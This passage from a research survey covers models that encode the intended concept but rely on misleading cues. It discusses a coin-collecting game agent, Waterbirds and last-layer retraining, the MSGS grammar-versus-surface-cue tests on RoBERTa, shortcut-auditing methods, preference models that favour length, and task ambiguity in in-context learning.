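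An agent can miss the coin because it ignores it or because an enemy kills it on the way, and the percentages don't separate the two. Individual levels do suggest a change of goal. In one, the standard agent kept jumping against the right wall with the coin visible behind it, while the repaired agent turned back to collect it. But only the repaired agent had practised on levels with moved coins. Giving the standard agent the same practice, with a reward for reaching the right end, would show how much of the gain came from familiarity with such levels. Testing an agent trained on the true reward in these levels would show how much of the remaining 28.3% is due to the game's difficulty.

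The paper describes the method as using no new reward information in the new levels. This is accurate for the prudent agent, but the human choice is a label that identifies the right candidate. One label is very little supervision, but it was enough because the algorithm had already narrowed the possibilities to two and found images that distinguished them. Those candidates came from stored images of the game, so the method could work even if the original agent's network did not represent the coin at all.

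## Image classifiers that encode the object and judge by the background

The Waterbirds dataset contains images much like the cow on the beach. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues built it in 2019 by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of places. A classifier has to tell water birds from land birds. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird, with water birds over water and land birds on land. The other 240 show a water bird on land or a land bird over water.

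A classifier that judged only by the background would be right on 95% of images like these but wrong on every image with a rare combination. One that judged only by the bird would do about equally well on all four combinations of bird and background. Researchers therefore report both average accuracy and *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, took ResNet-50, an image network already trained on ImageNet photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds. Its average accuracy was 98.1% with the combinations of bird and background weighted as in training, but its worst-group accuracy was 74.9%. The background influenced the network's answers but did not fully determine them.

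### Testing the bird without its background

Kirichenko and colleagues trained several of these networks on different versions of the data. They then tested what each had learned about birds, using ordinary images and images of the same birds against plain grey.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
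| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the background was replaced with grey, the networks trained on biased data recognised birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data, even when the biased data had no rare combinations of bird and background. A grey background might make one answer more likely, but the same effect on every image could not produce correct answers for both kinds of bird.

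The networks therefore used the intended concept, but the background outweighed it. In support of this, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a full image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the two-feature example. The failure is not specific to backgrounds, because it also occurred when they reversed the task and trained networks to name the background, with the bird as the misleading cue. When bird and background were perfectly correlated in training, worst-group accuracy fell to 36.1%, although the network scored 92.7% on backgrounds with no bird.

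The last row of the table is a reason to interpret worst-group accuracy with caution. A network trained only on birds against grey could not have learned the correlation from Waterbirds, yet it scored just 75.2% on ordinary images, perhaps because it had never had to pick a bird out of a cluttered scene. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), a study of models that match images with text, likewise warns that accuracy does not separate reliance on the background from confusion between similar classes. The evidence that a network misapplies a concept is stronger when, as here, the same network also does well once the background is removed.

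### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of such a network scores each class with a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. If those features already describe the bird well, changing only those weights should repair the classifier.

Kirichenko and colleagues first trained the whole network on the biased data as usual, then threw away the last layer and froze the rest. They drew a small set of images held out of training, with equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background, so that the background did not predict the bird. They ran these images through the frozen layers and fitted a new linear classifier to predict the bird from the resulting features, with a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

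Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a classifier stops using a cue that is right 95% of the time. A balanced subset of the original training images worked nearly as well as held-out images, giving a worst-group accuracy of 90.2%.

There were too few balanced images for a network to learn about birds from them alone. When Kirichenko and colleagues used them to train all the layers from scratch, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. But the images were enough to adjust how the last layer weighted existing features, so on Waterbirds the model had applied the wrong concept mainly because of how that layer originally weighted them.

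A network pretrained on ImageNet already has most of the bird features before it is trained on Waterbirds. With a new last layer, a network trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy. Without ImageNet pretraining, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. Waterbirds is therefore better evidence about how a network weights concepts than about how it learns them.

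CelebA, a much larger set of celebrity portraits, tests more directly whether a network can learn the right concept from biased data. The task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up only 1% of the images. A network trained on CelebA from scratch had a worst-group accuracy of 39.8%, and retraining its last layer raised this to 85.0%. Because the network had no earlier training, it must have learned about hair colour from the biased data itself.

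### Robust training mostly changes the weighting

*Group DRO* is a training method designed to prevent this failure by minimising the loss on whichever group the network currently handles worst. It requires a group label for every training image. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) asked whether group DRO produces better features or only a better last layer. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO gave 90.6%. After they retrained the last layer of both networks on balanced data, the ordinarily trained network reached 91.1% and the group DRO network reached 90.0%.

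Group DRO's advantage disappeared after the last layer was retrained, so it must have come mostly from how that layer weighted the features. Retraining also did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal. Across several image and text datasets, no robust method that Izmailov and colleagues tried beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after retraining.

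As in the two-feature example, a last layer may favour the wrong cue partly because that cue has a larger scale. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) analyses this advantage in wide-margin linear classifiers, which keep their squared weights as small as possible. A feature with nine times the variance of another needs a ninth of the squared weight to have the same effect on the score.

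*Whitening* removes this advantage by rescaling and recombining the features so that all have equal variance and none are correlated. In simulated data where a cue was five times as large as the intended feature and agreed with it 90% of the time, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer irrelevant features than training examples. It did not require anyone to identify the cue or label the groups. But whitening cannot separate a cue from a feature that is perfectly correlated with it, because the data then contain only one direction for both.

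### When the network does not learn the intended concept well

In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) tested last-layer retraining under such a perfect correlation. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph of an automobile, a truck, a cat or a dog, and the label was the class of the photograph. In training, the digit 1 appeared only with automobiles and cats, and the other digit only with trucks and dogs. The test set contained every combination of digit and class.

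The trained network used the digit to narrow the choice to two classes and the photograph to choose between them. When a dog appeared with the digit 1, the network called it a cat 99% of the time. Retraining the last layer raised the network's overall accuracy from 49.24% to only 68.12%, compared with 87.75% for a network trained on the photographs alone.

Once the network had read the digit, it only had to tell vehicles from animals, which it did correctly 96.83% of the time even before retraining. It never needed to tell a cat from a dog. If its features had contained nothing about that difference, a retrained last layer could only have guessed and would have got about half the images right. It got 68.12% right, which suggests that the features contained some of the information needed to tell cats from dogs, and reweighting the features cannot supply the rest.

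Kirichenko and colleagues saw a similar limit in networks trained from scratch on images that joined a digit to a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always matched the label, a retrained last layer could tell cars from trucks no better than one fitted to a network trained only on digits. When the digit matched 99% of the time, retraining came close to the accuracy of a network trained without the cue. In another test, the network sorted digits into five classes, each with its own usual colour. When colour and class were uncorrelated, worst-group accuracy was 94.5%.

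| Training digits in their class's usual colour | Worst group before retraining | Worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

At 95%, the damage was mostly in the weighting. At 99.5% and above, the features themselves had suffered too.

A calculation in Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, helps explain the pattern. Suppose a cue agrees with the label in a share λ of examples, and the network has learned to trust it exactly that much. Where the cue is right, the network gives the correct answer a probability of λ, which leaves an error of 1 − λ. Where the cue is wrong, the error is λ. The average error left to drive further learning is

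λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ),

compared with 1/2 for a network that has learned nothing. The push towards learning the intended feature is therefore 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the cue. That is 0.36 when the cue is right 90% of the time, 0.04 at 99%, and zero at 100%. In simulations with unlimited fresh data, networks still learned the intended feature perfectly at 99%, but slowly. With limited data, slower learning went with worse final performance.

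Complexity matters because a network learns a simple cue early, and its learning of the intended feature slows from that point. Qiu and colleagues varied the complexity of both in artificial data and found that even a cue almost as complex as the intended feature delayed learning of that feature. Mostly separate groups of neurons encoded the cue and the feature, and the cue neurons persisted after the network had learned the feature. Last-layer retraining worked by reducing the weights on the cue neurons.

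Noise can damage the intended concept even when the correlation is imperfect. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed a simple linear network in which neither feature predicts the label exactly. If η_core is the noise in the relation between the intended feature and the label, and η_spu is the noise in the cue, the training loss is lowest when the intended feature gets a share

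α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

of the weight. Equal noise gives a share of one half, and twice as much noise in the intended feature gives one fifth. A network with few features stores the two as a mixture. If the intended feature is a small part of the mixture, retraining has to amplify the whole mixture to recover it, which amplifies the cue as well.

In the original Waterbirds, the label always matches the bird and the background is wrong 5% of the time, so the bird is the better predictor. Ye and colleagues made the bird less reliable by flipping labels. They then fitted a new last layer to both the original ImageNet network and the network trained on Waterbirds, and compared the two. With no flipped labels, training on Waterbirds improved worst-group accuracy by 1.81 points. With 6% of labels flipped, just above the background's 5% error rate, training made the network's initially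 good bird features worse and lowered accuracy. With 10% flipped, the drop was 5.5 points.

Some biases arise before the last layer, so retraining that layer only partly corrects them. Kirichenko and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on images that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. A standard network classified these by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

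### Finding shortcuts in trained networks

The Waterbirds experiments start from a known cue. In practice, an auditor may have a list of suspected cues, such as a patient's sex or a mark left by a camera, and need to know which ones a network relies on. Separate probes for each cue can mislead because the cues are often correlated.

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, August 2026) proposes analysing all the suspects together. For each layer, the method finds the combinations of suspects and the outcome (the label the network is meant to predict) that vary most closely with the activations. It then divides the variance each combination explains among its contributors, starting with the strongest and crediting each later one only with what it adds. Any remaining variance counts as unexplained.

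They tested this on networks that classify skin lesions, after pasting a microscope-lens artefact into varying proportions of the melanoma images used for training. As that proportion rose from zero to 90%, the artefact's share of the importance ICON assigned to the listed concepts and outcome classes rose from about zero to 43% at the output. They then audited a network trained without the artefact, using images in which artefact and melanoma were increasingly correlated. In the last two layers, the artefact's share stayed below 1% with ICON but reached up to 12% with a linear probe. Early layers of this network encoded the artefact and later layers filtered it out, whereas in a network trained to rely on the artefact, it persisted to the output.

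Rane and colleagues also tested ICON on a network trained on brain scans, without planting an answer for it to find. The network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex, while probes also pointed to binge drinking itself and several health measures. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, which suggests that most of its apparent ability to detect binge drinking had come from using sex.

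The retraining was important because ICON measures associations and does not intervene on the network. ICON also assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly. Giving shared variance to the strongest contributor reduces false alarms, but it could hide a real shortcut that is closely correlated with a stronger contributor. ICON cannot identify a concept missing from its list. In a network that estimates age from brain scans, it left about 22% of the variation in the output unexplained, which could reflect missing concepts, nonlinear encoding or both.

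*SPELUNKA* (2026) draws candidate cues from image captions instead of starting with a list. One model writes captions for a set of images, and another extracts the objects, descriptions and settings they mention. After merging synonyms, the method looks for associations between these items and the answers of the model under study. This can reveal cues that nobody suspected, but only if the captions mention them, so it would probably miss a faint scanner artefact.

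### Do larger vision models rely less on the background?

Larger models usually do better when the background is the only misleading cue. In *A²* (2026), a small version of DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images, reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on Waterbirds, and a version about fifty times larger reached 94.9%. Both received only the centre of each picture, which makes the task easier because the birds tend to be there. Without the crop, the small version reached 72.7%. Better pretraining also helps last-layer retraining. Izmailov and colleagues reached 97.2% with a large network pretrained on an expanded ImageNet, although that dataset has classes for many of the Waterbirds species.

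Model size matters less once a method deals with the background directly. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested such a method on training data in which bird and background always matched. With CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, worst-group accuracy rose from 90.58% for the smallest version to 93.99% for the largest.

Larger models are not reliably better when there are several cues. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 CLIP-like models without further training. In their hardest test, UrbanCars, a model must classify a car as an urban or a country type when both the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may be misleading. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy, where 1 would mean that a larger model always does better, was 0.49 when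 the background conflicted with the car and 0.16 when both cues did. The correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.05.

In 26 comparisons where only model size differed, the larger model scored on average 2.63 points higher on ImageNet but 4.22 points lower in the worst UrbanCars group. The worst-group results varied widely, with 12 gains and 13 losses. Worst-group accuracy was more consistently related to the amount of training data, with a correlation of 0.41. The largest model that Sarridis and colleagues tested had 3.6 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger multimodal models now in use.

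The wording of the class descriptions can matter more than the size of the model. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) tested two versions of CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class, on a variant of Waterbirds with a second misleading cue. With descriptions based on species, worst-group accuracy was 73.6% for the smaller version and 83.5% for the larger. With descriptions that mentioned habitat, it fell to 32.8% and 34.5%, which left the larger version with almost no advantage. The images and networks were the same, so the descriptions had changed which concept the models applied.

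## A language model that encodes grammar and classifies by surface cues

The Waterbirds networks got most of their knowledge of birds from pretraining, but those experiments did not show how the amount of pretraining affects which cue a network uses. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Learning Which Features Matter*, using language models pretrained on between 1 million and about 30 billion words. They tested separately whether each model could represent a grammatical feature and whether it would use that feature when a simpler cue fitted the labels equally well. Models could represent most of the grammatical features with far less pretraining than they needed to prefer them over the simpler cues.

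All the models are versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT. In pretraining, the network learns to fill in hidden words in a text. Researchers then *fine-tune* it into a classifier by training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples. Concept selection happens during fine-tuning, but its outcome depends on what the network learned in pretraining.

### Twenty tasks that fit two rules

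The test set, MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set), pairs each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features, giving 20 tasks.

| Kind | Feature | What the classifier has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | Morphology | An irregular past-tense verb, such as "slept" |
| Grammatical | Syntactic category | An adjective |
| Grammatical | Syntactic construction | "Sue is eager to sleep" as opposed to "Sue is likely to sleep" |
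| Grammatical | Syntactic position | A main verb ending in "-ing" |
| Surface | Absolute position | "The" as the first word |
| Surface | Length | More than a set number of words |
| Surface | Lexical content | "The" anywhere in the sentence |
| Surface | Relative position | "The" before "a" |
| Surface | Orthography | Capital letters in the style of a title |

The syntactic construction feature is the least obvious. The two sentences about Sue look alike, but in the first Sue is eager, while in the second her sleeping is likely. Linguists call the first pattern *control* and the second *raising*.

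In each task, the grammatical rule and the surface rule give the same label to every training sentence and opposite labels to every test sentence. Here are some invented sentences for the task that pairs syntactic position with lexical content:

| Use | Sentence | Label if the rule is "main verb ends in -ing" | Label if the rule is "contains *the*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The nurse who sings is painting a door. | 1 | 1 |
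| Training | A nurse who is singing paints a door. | 0 | 0 |
| Test | A pilot who sings is washing a car. | 1 | 0 |
| Test | The pilot who is singing washes a car. | 0 | 1 |

Looking for "-ing" anywhere would not help, because all four sentences contain it. The classifier has to find the main verb.

A program generated the real sentences from templates. The test sentences use different templates from the training sentences and, for features that depend on vocabulary, different words, so a classifier that had only memorised the irregular verbs in its training sentences would fail the test. Another set of sentences uses the new templates but keeps the two rules in agreement, which shows whether the classifier can classify sentences from the new templates at all.

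### Measuring representation and preference

To measure preference, Warstadt and colleagues calculated the Matthews correlation between a classifier's answers and the labels that the grammatical rule gives to the test sentences. They call this the *linguistic bias score*. It is 1 if the classifier always follows the grammatical rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule. Suppose the classifier agrees with the grammatical rule on a share a of the sentences that have the feature and a share b of those that lack it. With equal numbers of both, the score is

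(a + b − 1) / √(1 − (a − b)²).

When a and b are equal, this simplifies to 2a − 1, so a classifier that follows the grammatical rule 75% of the time scores 0.5. A score of zero could mean that the classifier follows each rule half the time or that it is guessing.

A model's preference between two features means little if it cannot represent one of them. Warstadt and colleagues therefore added nine control tasks, one for each feature, with no competing rule. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of each pretrained model on each control task and again tested it on new templates. If the copy scored below 0.7, which is 85% accuracy when errors are balanced, they discarded that model's results at the same learning rate for every task involving the feature.

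Unlike a probe, this control changes the network's own weights through fine-tuning. It shows that a model can readily learn to classify by a feature, though part of that learning may happen during fine-tuning. The separate vocabularies limit how much, because labels on sentences with "slept" teach a classifier nothing about "drew" unless the pretrained model already represents the two verbs as similar in some way.

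Probes on the same models support the control results. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020), Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues froze the models and trained probes for a range of linguistic features, with untrained networks as a baseline. About 10 million words of pretraining produced 90% of the improvement on syntactic features, and the gains had nearly stopped by 100 million words.

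### Early representation, late preference

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of text. They also included the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. The models pretrained on 1 million words have 45 million parameters, and the rest have 125 million. The experiment took 3,471 fine-tuning runs.

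On the control tasks, most models scored close to the maximum for most features, even after only 1 million words. The exceptions were adjectives and the control construction, which models handled poorly with fewer than 100 million words.

On the ambiguous tasks, however, all twelve of the smaller-data models mostly followed the surface rule, including those pretrained on 1 billion words. Only RoBERTa-base followed the grammatical rule with any regularity, and it still often followed the surface rule. The overall preference for grammar therefore appeared only with more than a thousand times as much text as the models needed to represent the irregular-verb and main-verb features, and more than ten times as much as they needed to represent the other two.

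These factors depend partly on which features are tested. Warstadt and colleagues left out several that their models did not encode in early trials. One was whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms. Even with no competing cue, only RoBERTa-base could learn to detect this. Some linguistic knowledge therefore takes much longer to acquire, and a test set that included it would show a smaller gap.

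The step from 1 billion to 30 billion words is also less controlled than the others. RoBERTa-base is a single model from another team, and it was pretrained on news and web pages in addition to the encyclopedia articles and books used for the smaller models. Its stronger preference for grammar could come from the variety of the text as well as the amount.

### Which surface cues win

Results differed greatly between features, which the averages over the 20 tasks don't show. Most models ignored sentence length and followed the grammatical rule, even without disambiguating examples. But models strongly favoured title-style capitals over grammar. They also tended to favour the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a", though less strongly.

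More pretraining changed some of these preferences. RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually classified by the grammatical feature even when "the" appeared in every positive training sentence and no negative one. But Warstadt and colleagues point out that, despite its extra pretraining, RoBERTa-base still adopts surface rules on ordinary language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They suggest that the concepts these tasks require combine grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world, and that a model therefore needs more data both to represent them and to prefer them.

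Nothing in the training data favours the adjective or the irregular verb over the capitals. MSGS treats grammar as the intended concept because grammatical rules are usually more useful in language tasks. In other tasks, grammar could be the misleading cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) examines whether large language models rely on the syntactic patterns of their training data instead of the meaning of a request, and there a preference for syntax would be the failure.

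### Adding a few disambiguating examples

In a further experiment, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences (10, 30 or 100 sentences) with disambiguating ones, labelled by the grammatical rule. A classifier that followed the surface rule would still label at least 99% of its training sentences correctly. For each amount of pretraining, the table gives the range in which the grammatical rule began to overtake the surface rule.

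| Words of pretraining | Share of disambiguating sentences | Number out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Shift incomplete at 1% | More than 100 |
| 10 million | 0.3% to 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 0.3% to 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | Shift already under way at 0% | Few or none |

In a typical task, which pairs irregular verbs with capitalization, RoBERTa-base needed 10 disambiguating sentences to adopt the grammatical rule, while models trained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100. The models trained on 1 million words eventually stopped following capitalization but never adopted the grammatical rule.

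A hundred well-chosen labels would cost a developer much less than a hundred times more pretraining text, and here they had a similar or larger effect. But each of those hundred sentences contradicted the one surface cue that competed with grammar in that task. Real data may contain many such cues, including some the developer doesn't know about. There is also no share of disambiguating examples that is enough in general. In Waterbirds, they made up 5% of the training images, and the network still made errors because of the background.

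### Is preference more than ease of use?

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that during pretraining a model first learns to extract features and then, much more slowly, learns which ones matter. A simpler explanation is that grammatical features keep getting easier to use after the control scores have reached their maximum, and that a fine-tuned model uses whichever feature is easiest. This would be the same availability effect as in the earlier two-feature example.

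There is some evidence for the simpler explanation. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on a 2021 result by Lovering and colleagues. They could predict how much a feature influences a fine-tuned model from how easily a classifier can extract the feature after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain. On this account, more pretraining makes a feature easier to extract and disambiguating sentences add evidence for it, so either can change which feature the model relies on.

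Zhang and colleagues' results count somewhat against this explanation. They also measured directly how easily grammatical features could be extracted, using the number of bits needed to describe a probe and its remaining errors. Most of the improvement in this measure came before 100 million words of training text, well before the models preferred grammar. However, on many tasks the probe itself became simpler with more text, though not consistently. The study also did not measure surface features, and preference should depend on how the two kinds of feature compare.

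MSGS also doesn't show what happens to the grammatical feature when a model follows the surface rule. The control tasks establish that one copy of a model can classify by grammar, but a different copy, fine-tuned on ambiguous data, follows the surface rule. Probes and interventions on the second copy would show whether the grammatical feature is unused, outweighed or lost. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports similar tests on models trained on artificial tasks. Fine-tuning at a small learning rate on data with a misleading cue made a small change on top of the original capability. Probes could still detect that capability, and removing just 5 to 15 neurons improved performance on the original task.

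### Later results on MSGS

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on no more text than a child might hear. Its first round, in 2023, used a reduced version of MSGS with five control tasks and six ambiguous ones. The ambiguous tasks pair three of the grammatical features with two surface cues, the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a". *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) compares the entrants with RoBERTa-base and with Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The two entrants shown below, ELC-BERT and Contextualizer, were trained on only 100 million words.

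| Grammatical feature and surface cue | Llama 2 | RoBERTa-base | ELC-BERT | Contextualizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control construction, contains "the" | 0.93 | 0.46 | −0.51 | 0.88 |
| Control construction, "the" before "a" | 0.23 | −0.58 | −0.46 | 0.71 |
| Main verb in "-ing", contains "the" | −0.77 | −0.95 | 0.71 | −0.32 |
| Main verb in "-ing", "the" before "a" | −0.96 | −0.94 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
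| Adjective, contains "the" | −0.19 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Adjective, "the" before "a" | −0.74 | −0.57 | −0.53 | −0.35 |
| Average | −0.24 | −0.37 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Llama 2 has more than 500 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base and was trained on far more text, but its average is only slightly higher, and it still favours surface cues. The two entrants, ELC-BERT and Contextualizer, both did better. ELC-BERT changes the architecture so that each layer receives a weighted mix of all earlier layers' outputs, and its developers trained it for more than 450 passes through the text. Contextualizer's developers repeatedly combined passages from different contexts into new training samples. More text is therefore not the only way to strengthen a preference for grammar.

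The overall MSGS scores in the challenge's main results are higher, at 0.26 for Llama 2 and 0.24 for RoBERTa-base. They appear to include the control tasks, so they mix a model's ability to represent features with its preference for them. Control scores can be high even when the preference is weak. *Mini Minds* (2023), which describes two small entrants, reports control scores above 0.9, except for the syntactic control construction, and lower scores on the ambiguous tasks.

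The six-task averages can't be compared with the 2020 results because the reduced set leaves out the weakest surface cue, length, and the strongest, capitals. Individual scores vary a lot. RoBERTa-base scored −0.95 when a main verb in "-ing" competed with "the", although in 2020 it had usually favoured grammar over that cue. The change may be partly because the organisers removed sentences with rare words and used their own fine-tuning settings. Repeated runs would show how much depends on chance. *More Room for Language* (2024), which used MSGS to study models pretrained with retrieved text, ran each pair of features 20 times and again found that preferences differ by feature.

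*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) does not list MSGS among the evaluation tasks for the following round. Recent tests of larger models use other designs. *CxMP* (2026) measures whether models understand grammatical constructions without fine-tuning them. Mid-sized models' scores differed widely between variants of the same construction, which suggests that they were using rules such as choosing the nearest noun. The differences were smaller in larger models, which is encouraging. But *CxMP* does not set two equally good rules against each other, so it does not measure preference as MSGS does.

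### What this implies for chat models

An MSGS score describes a pretrained model together with a fine-tuning procedure. Chat models are usually given new tasks in a prompt, with no change to their weights, and the same model might favour a different feature when it learns a task this way. The BabyLM organisers could not compare fine-tuning with prompting for their baseline models, which often performed at chance when given only a few examples in a prompt.

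Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 models up to eight examples of turning a statement into a question. The examples fit both a grammatical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, and a positional rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb. The rules give different questions for a sentence like "The dogs that have barked haven't eaten". The grammatical rule gives "Haven't the dogs that have barked eaten?", and the positional rule gives "Have the dogs that barked haven't eaten?" Most of the models did well when both rules gave the same question, but even very large ones sometimes followed the positional rule when the questions differed.

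Model size did not explain the differences well. CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters and extra training on program code, did better at forming questions than Llama 2 with 70 billion. A GPT-3.5 model trained with human feedback generalised worse than a similar one without it, though the researchers call this finding preliminary. The effect of human feedback may depend on the task. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) found that an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model followed the intended feature more often than the base model on sentence-pair tasks.

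A model can therefore represent a feature without preferring it, even when it has not been fine-tuned for a specific task, but RoBERTa's particular preferences are a poor guide to those of a chat model. The models in these prompting experiments are also several generations old, so the rates at which they followed surface rules are not reliable estimates for current systems.

Developers often train a chat model on scores from a *preference model*, a network fine-tuned on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. If longer responses also tend to be better in those comparisons, the preference model can learn to score by length instead of quality, much as a classifier in MSGS can learn a surface cue instead of a grammatical feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models rely too much on surface features such as length. Further fine-tuning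 on pairs where the response that exaggerated such a feature was the worse one reduced the models' average miscalibration by 6.9%, a much smaller effect than disambiguating sentences had in MSGS.

This later training may also change how much a model relies on cues it already represents. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied cues in a prompt that pull a model towards a particular answer. It suggests, as one interpretation, that pretraining lets the model register such a cue, and that alignment tuning, the later training that makes a model follow instructions, increases the cue's influence on the answer. The paper leaves to future work the controlled fine-tuning experiments that would test this.

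Theoretical work cited in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) shows that reliance on a misleading feature can persist even with unlimited preference data, because it comes from correlations in the training distribution. The paper proposes adding "ties", pairs of equally good responses that differ only in misleading features such as length. A model trained on the original comparisons helps to choose a small set of ties by estimating how much each would reduce reliance on those features. The ties break a correlation, as the disambiguating sentences in MSGS do, but nobody has to specify which features are intended and which are misleading when choosing among the ties.

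## Inferring the intended task from instructions and examples

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, so they describe a task in a prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model must infer which concept they mean. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. When a prompt could have meant either of two simple concepts, a large 2022 model trained with human feedback could identify the intended one about as reliably as people could. But the same model sometimes kept to its preferred concept when half the examples in the prompt contradicted it, and several 2026 models often misjudge whether a rule in their examples applies to the question.

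### How one example settles the task

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiBench, a benchmark of six classification tasks built from three pairs of features. In each task, the sentences vary in both features of a pair, but only one feature determines the label. The pairs are the subject (human or animal) and the place (indoors or outdoors); the pronoun ("he" or "she") and the kind of leader mentioned (religious or secular); and the noun (a proper name or not) and the verb (negated or not). Each feature is the intended concept in one task.

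An informative instruction names the feature. It might tell the model to output X if the sentence refers to an outdoor location and Y otherwise. An uninformative instruction has the same form but puts "category withheld" in place of the feature, so the model has to rely on labelled examples such as these:

| Sentence | Subject | Place | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hawk is in the canyon. | Animal | Outdoors | X |
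| The director is in the museum. | Human | Indoors | Y |
| The hiker is in the meadow. | Human | Outdoors | X |

The first two sentences fit both concepts. If the subject determined the label, the hiker would get Y, like the director. The hiker's label is X, so the place must determine the label.

A longer version of the test uses 20 sentences with an uninformative instruction. The two features vary independently, and the participant predicts each label in turn. Consider an ideal learner that knows the two candidate features but not which one is intended. It has to guess the first label. Each later sentence has an even chance of separating the candidates. If they agree, the learner is right. If they disagree, it guesses, and the correct label then shows which feature is intended. The chance that the candidates are still tied before sentence n is 1/2^(n−2), for n of 2 or more. Half of the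 next sentences separate them, and half of the guesses on those are wrong, so the expected accuracy is

1 − (1/4) × 1/2^(n−2) = 1 − 1/2^n.

That is 75% on the second sentence, 94% on the fourth and 99.9% on the tenth.

### Scale and human feedback

Tamkin and colleagues gave the 20-sentence test to 96 people, 16 for each task, and showed them the correct label after every answer. The models received all 20 sentences in one prompt, and the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to each label. Most of the models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, including curie (6.7 billion parameters) and davinci (175 billion).

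Neither size nor training on human feedback helped by itself. The larger davinci reliably did worse than curie. Feedback training made the curie-sized model worse but greatly improved the davinci-sized one, text-davinci-002, which approached or exceeded human accuracy across the tasks. Even the smallest models always produced a valid label by the end of the series, so misunderstanding the format does not explain their errors.

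The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of human feedback, because OpenAI had not published the sizes of its feedback-trained models, and their training data may also have differed from that of the ordinary models. Models could also score higher than the human participants, who made mistakes and may have tired over 20 sentences.

Some models could apply a concept that they could not name. After the twentieth sentence, Tamkin and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 to name the withheld category. It sometimes answered correctly for religious leaders and proper names, but struggled with the other tasks. Asking a model to describe the task may therefore be a poor way to find out which concept it is applying.

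### Fine-tuning on ambiguous prompts

Tamkin and colleagues suspected that text-davinci-002 had learned to resolve ambiguity from some ambiguous prompts with examples in its human-feedback data. To check this, they fine-tuned davinci on 272 prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two, whose features did not appear in the fine-tuning data. They repeated this with each pair of tasks held out.

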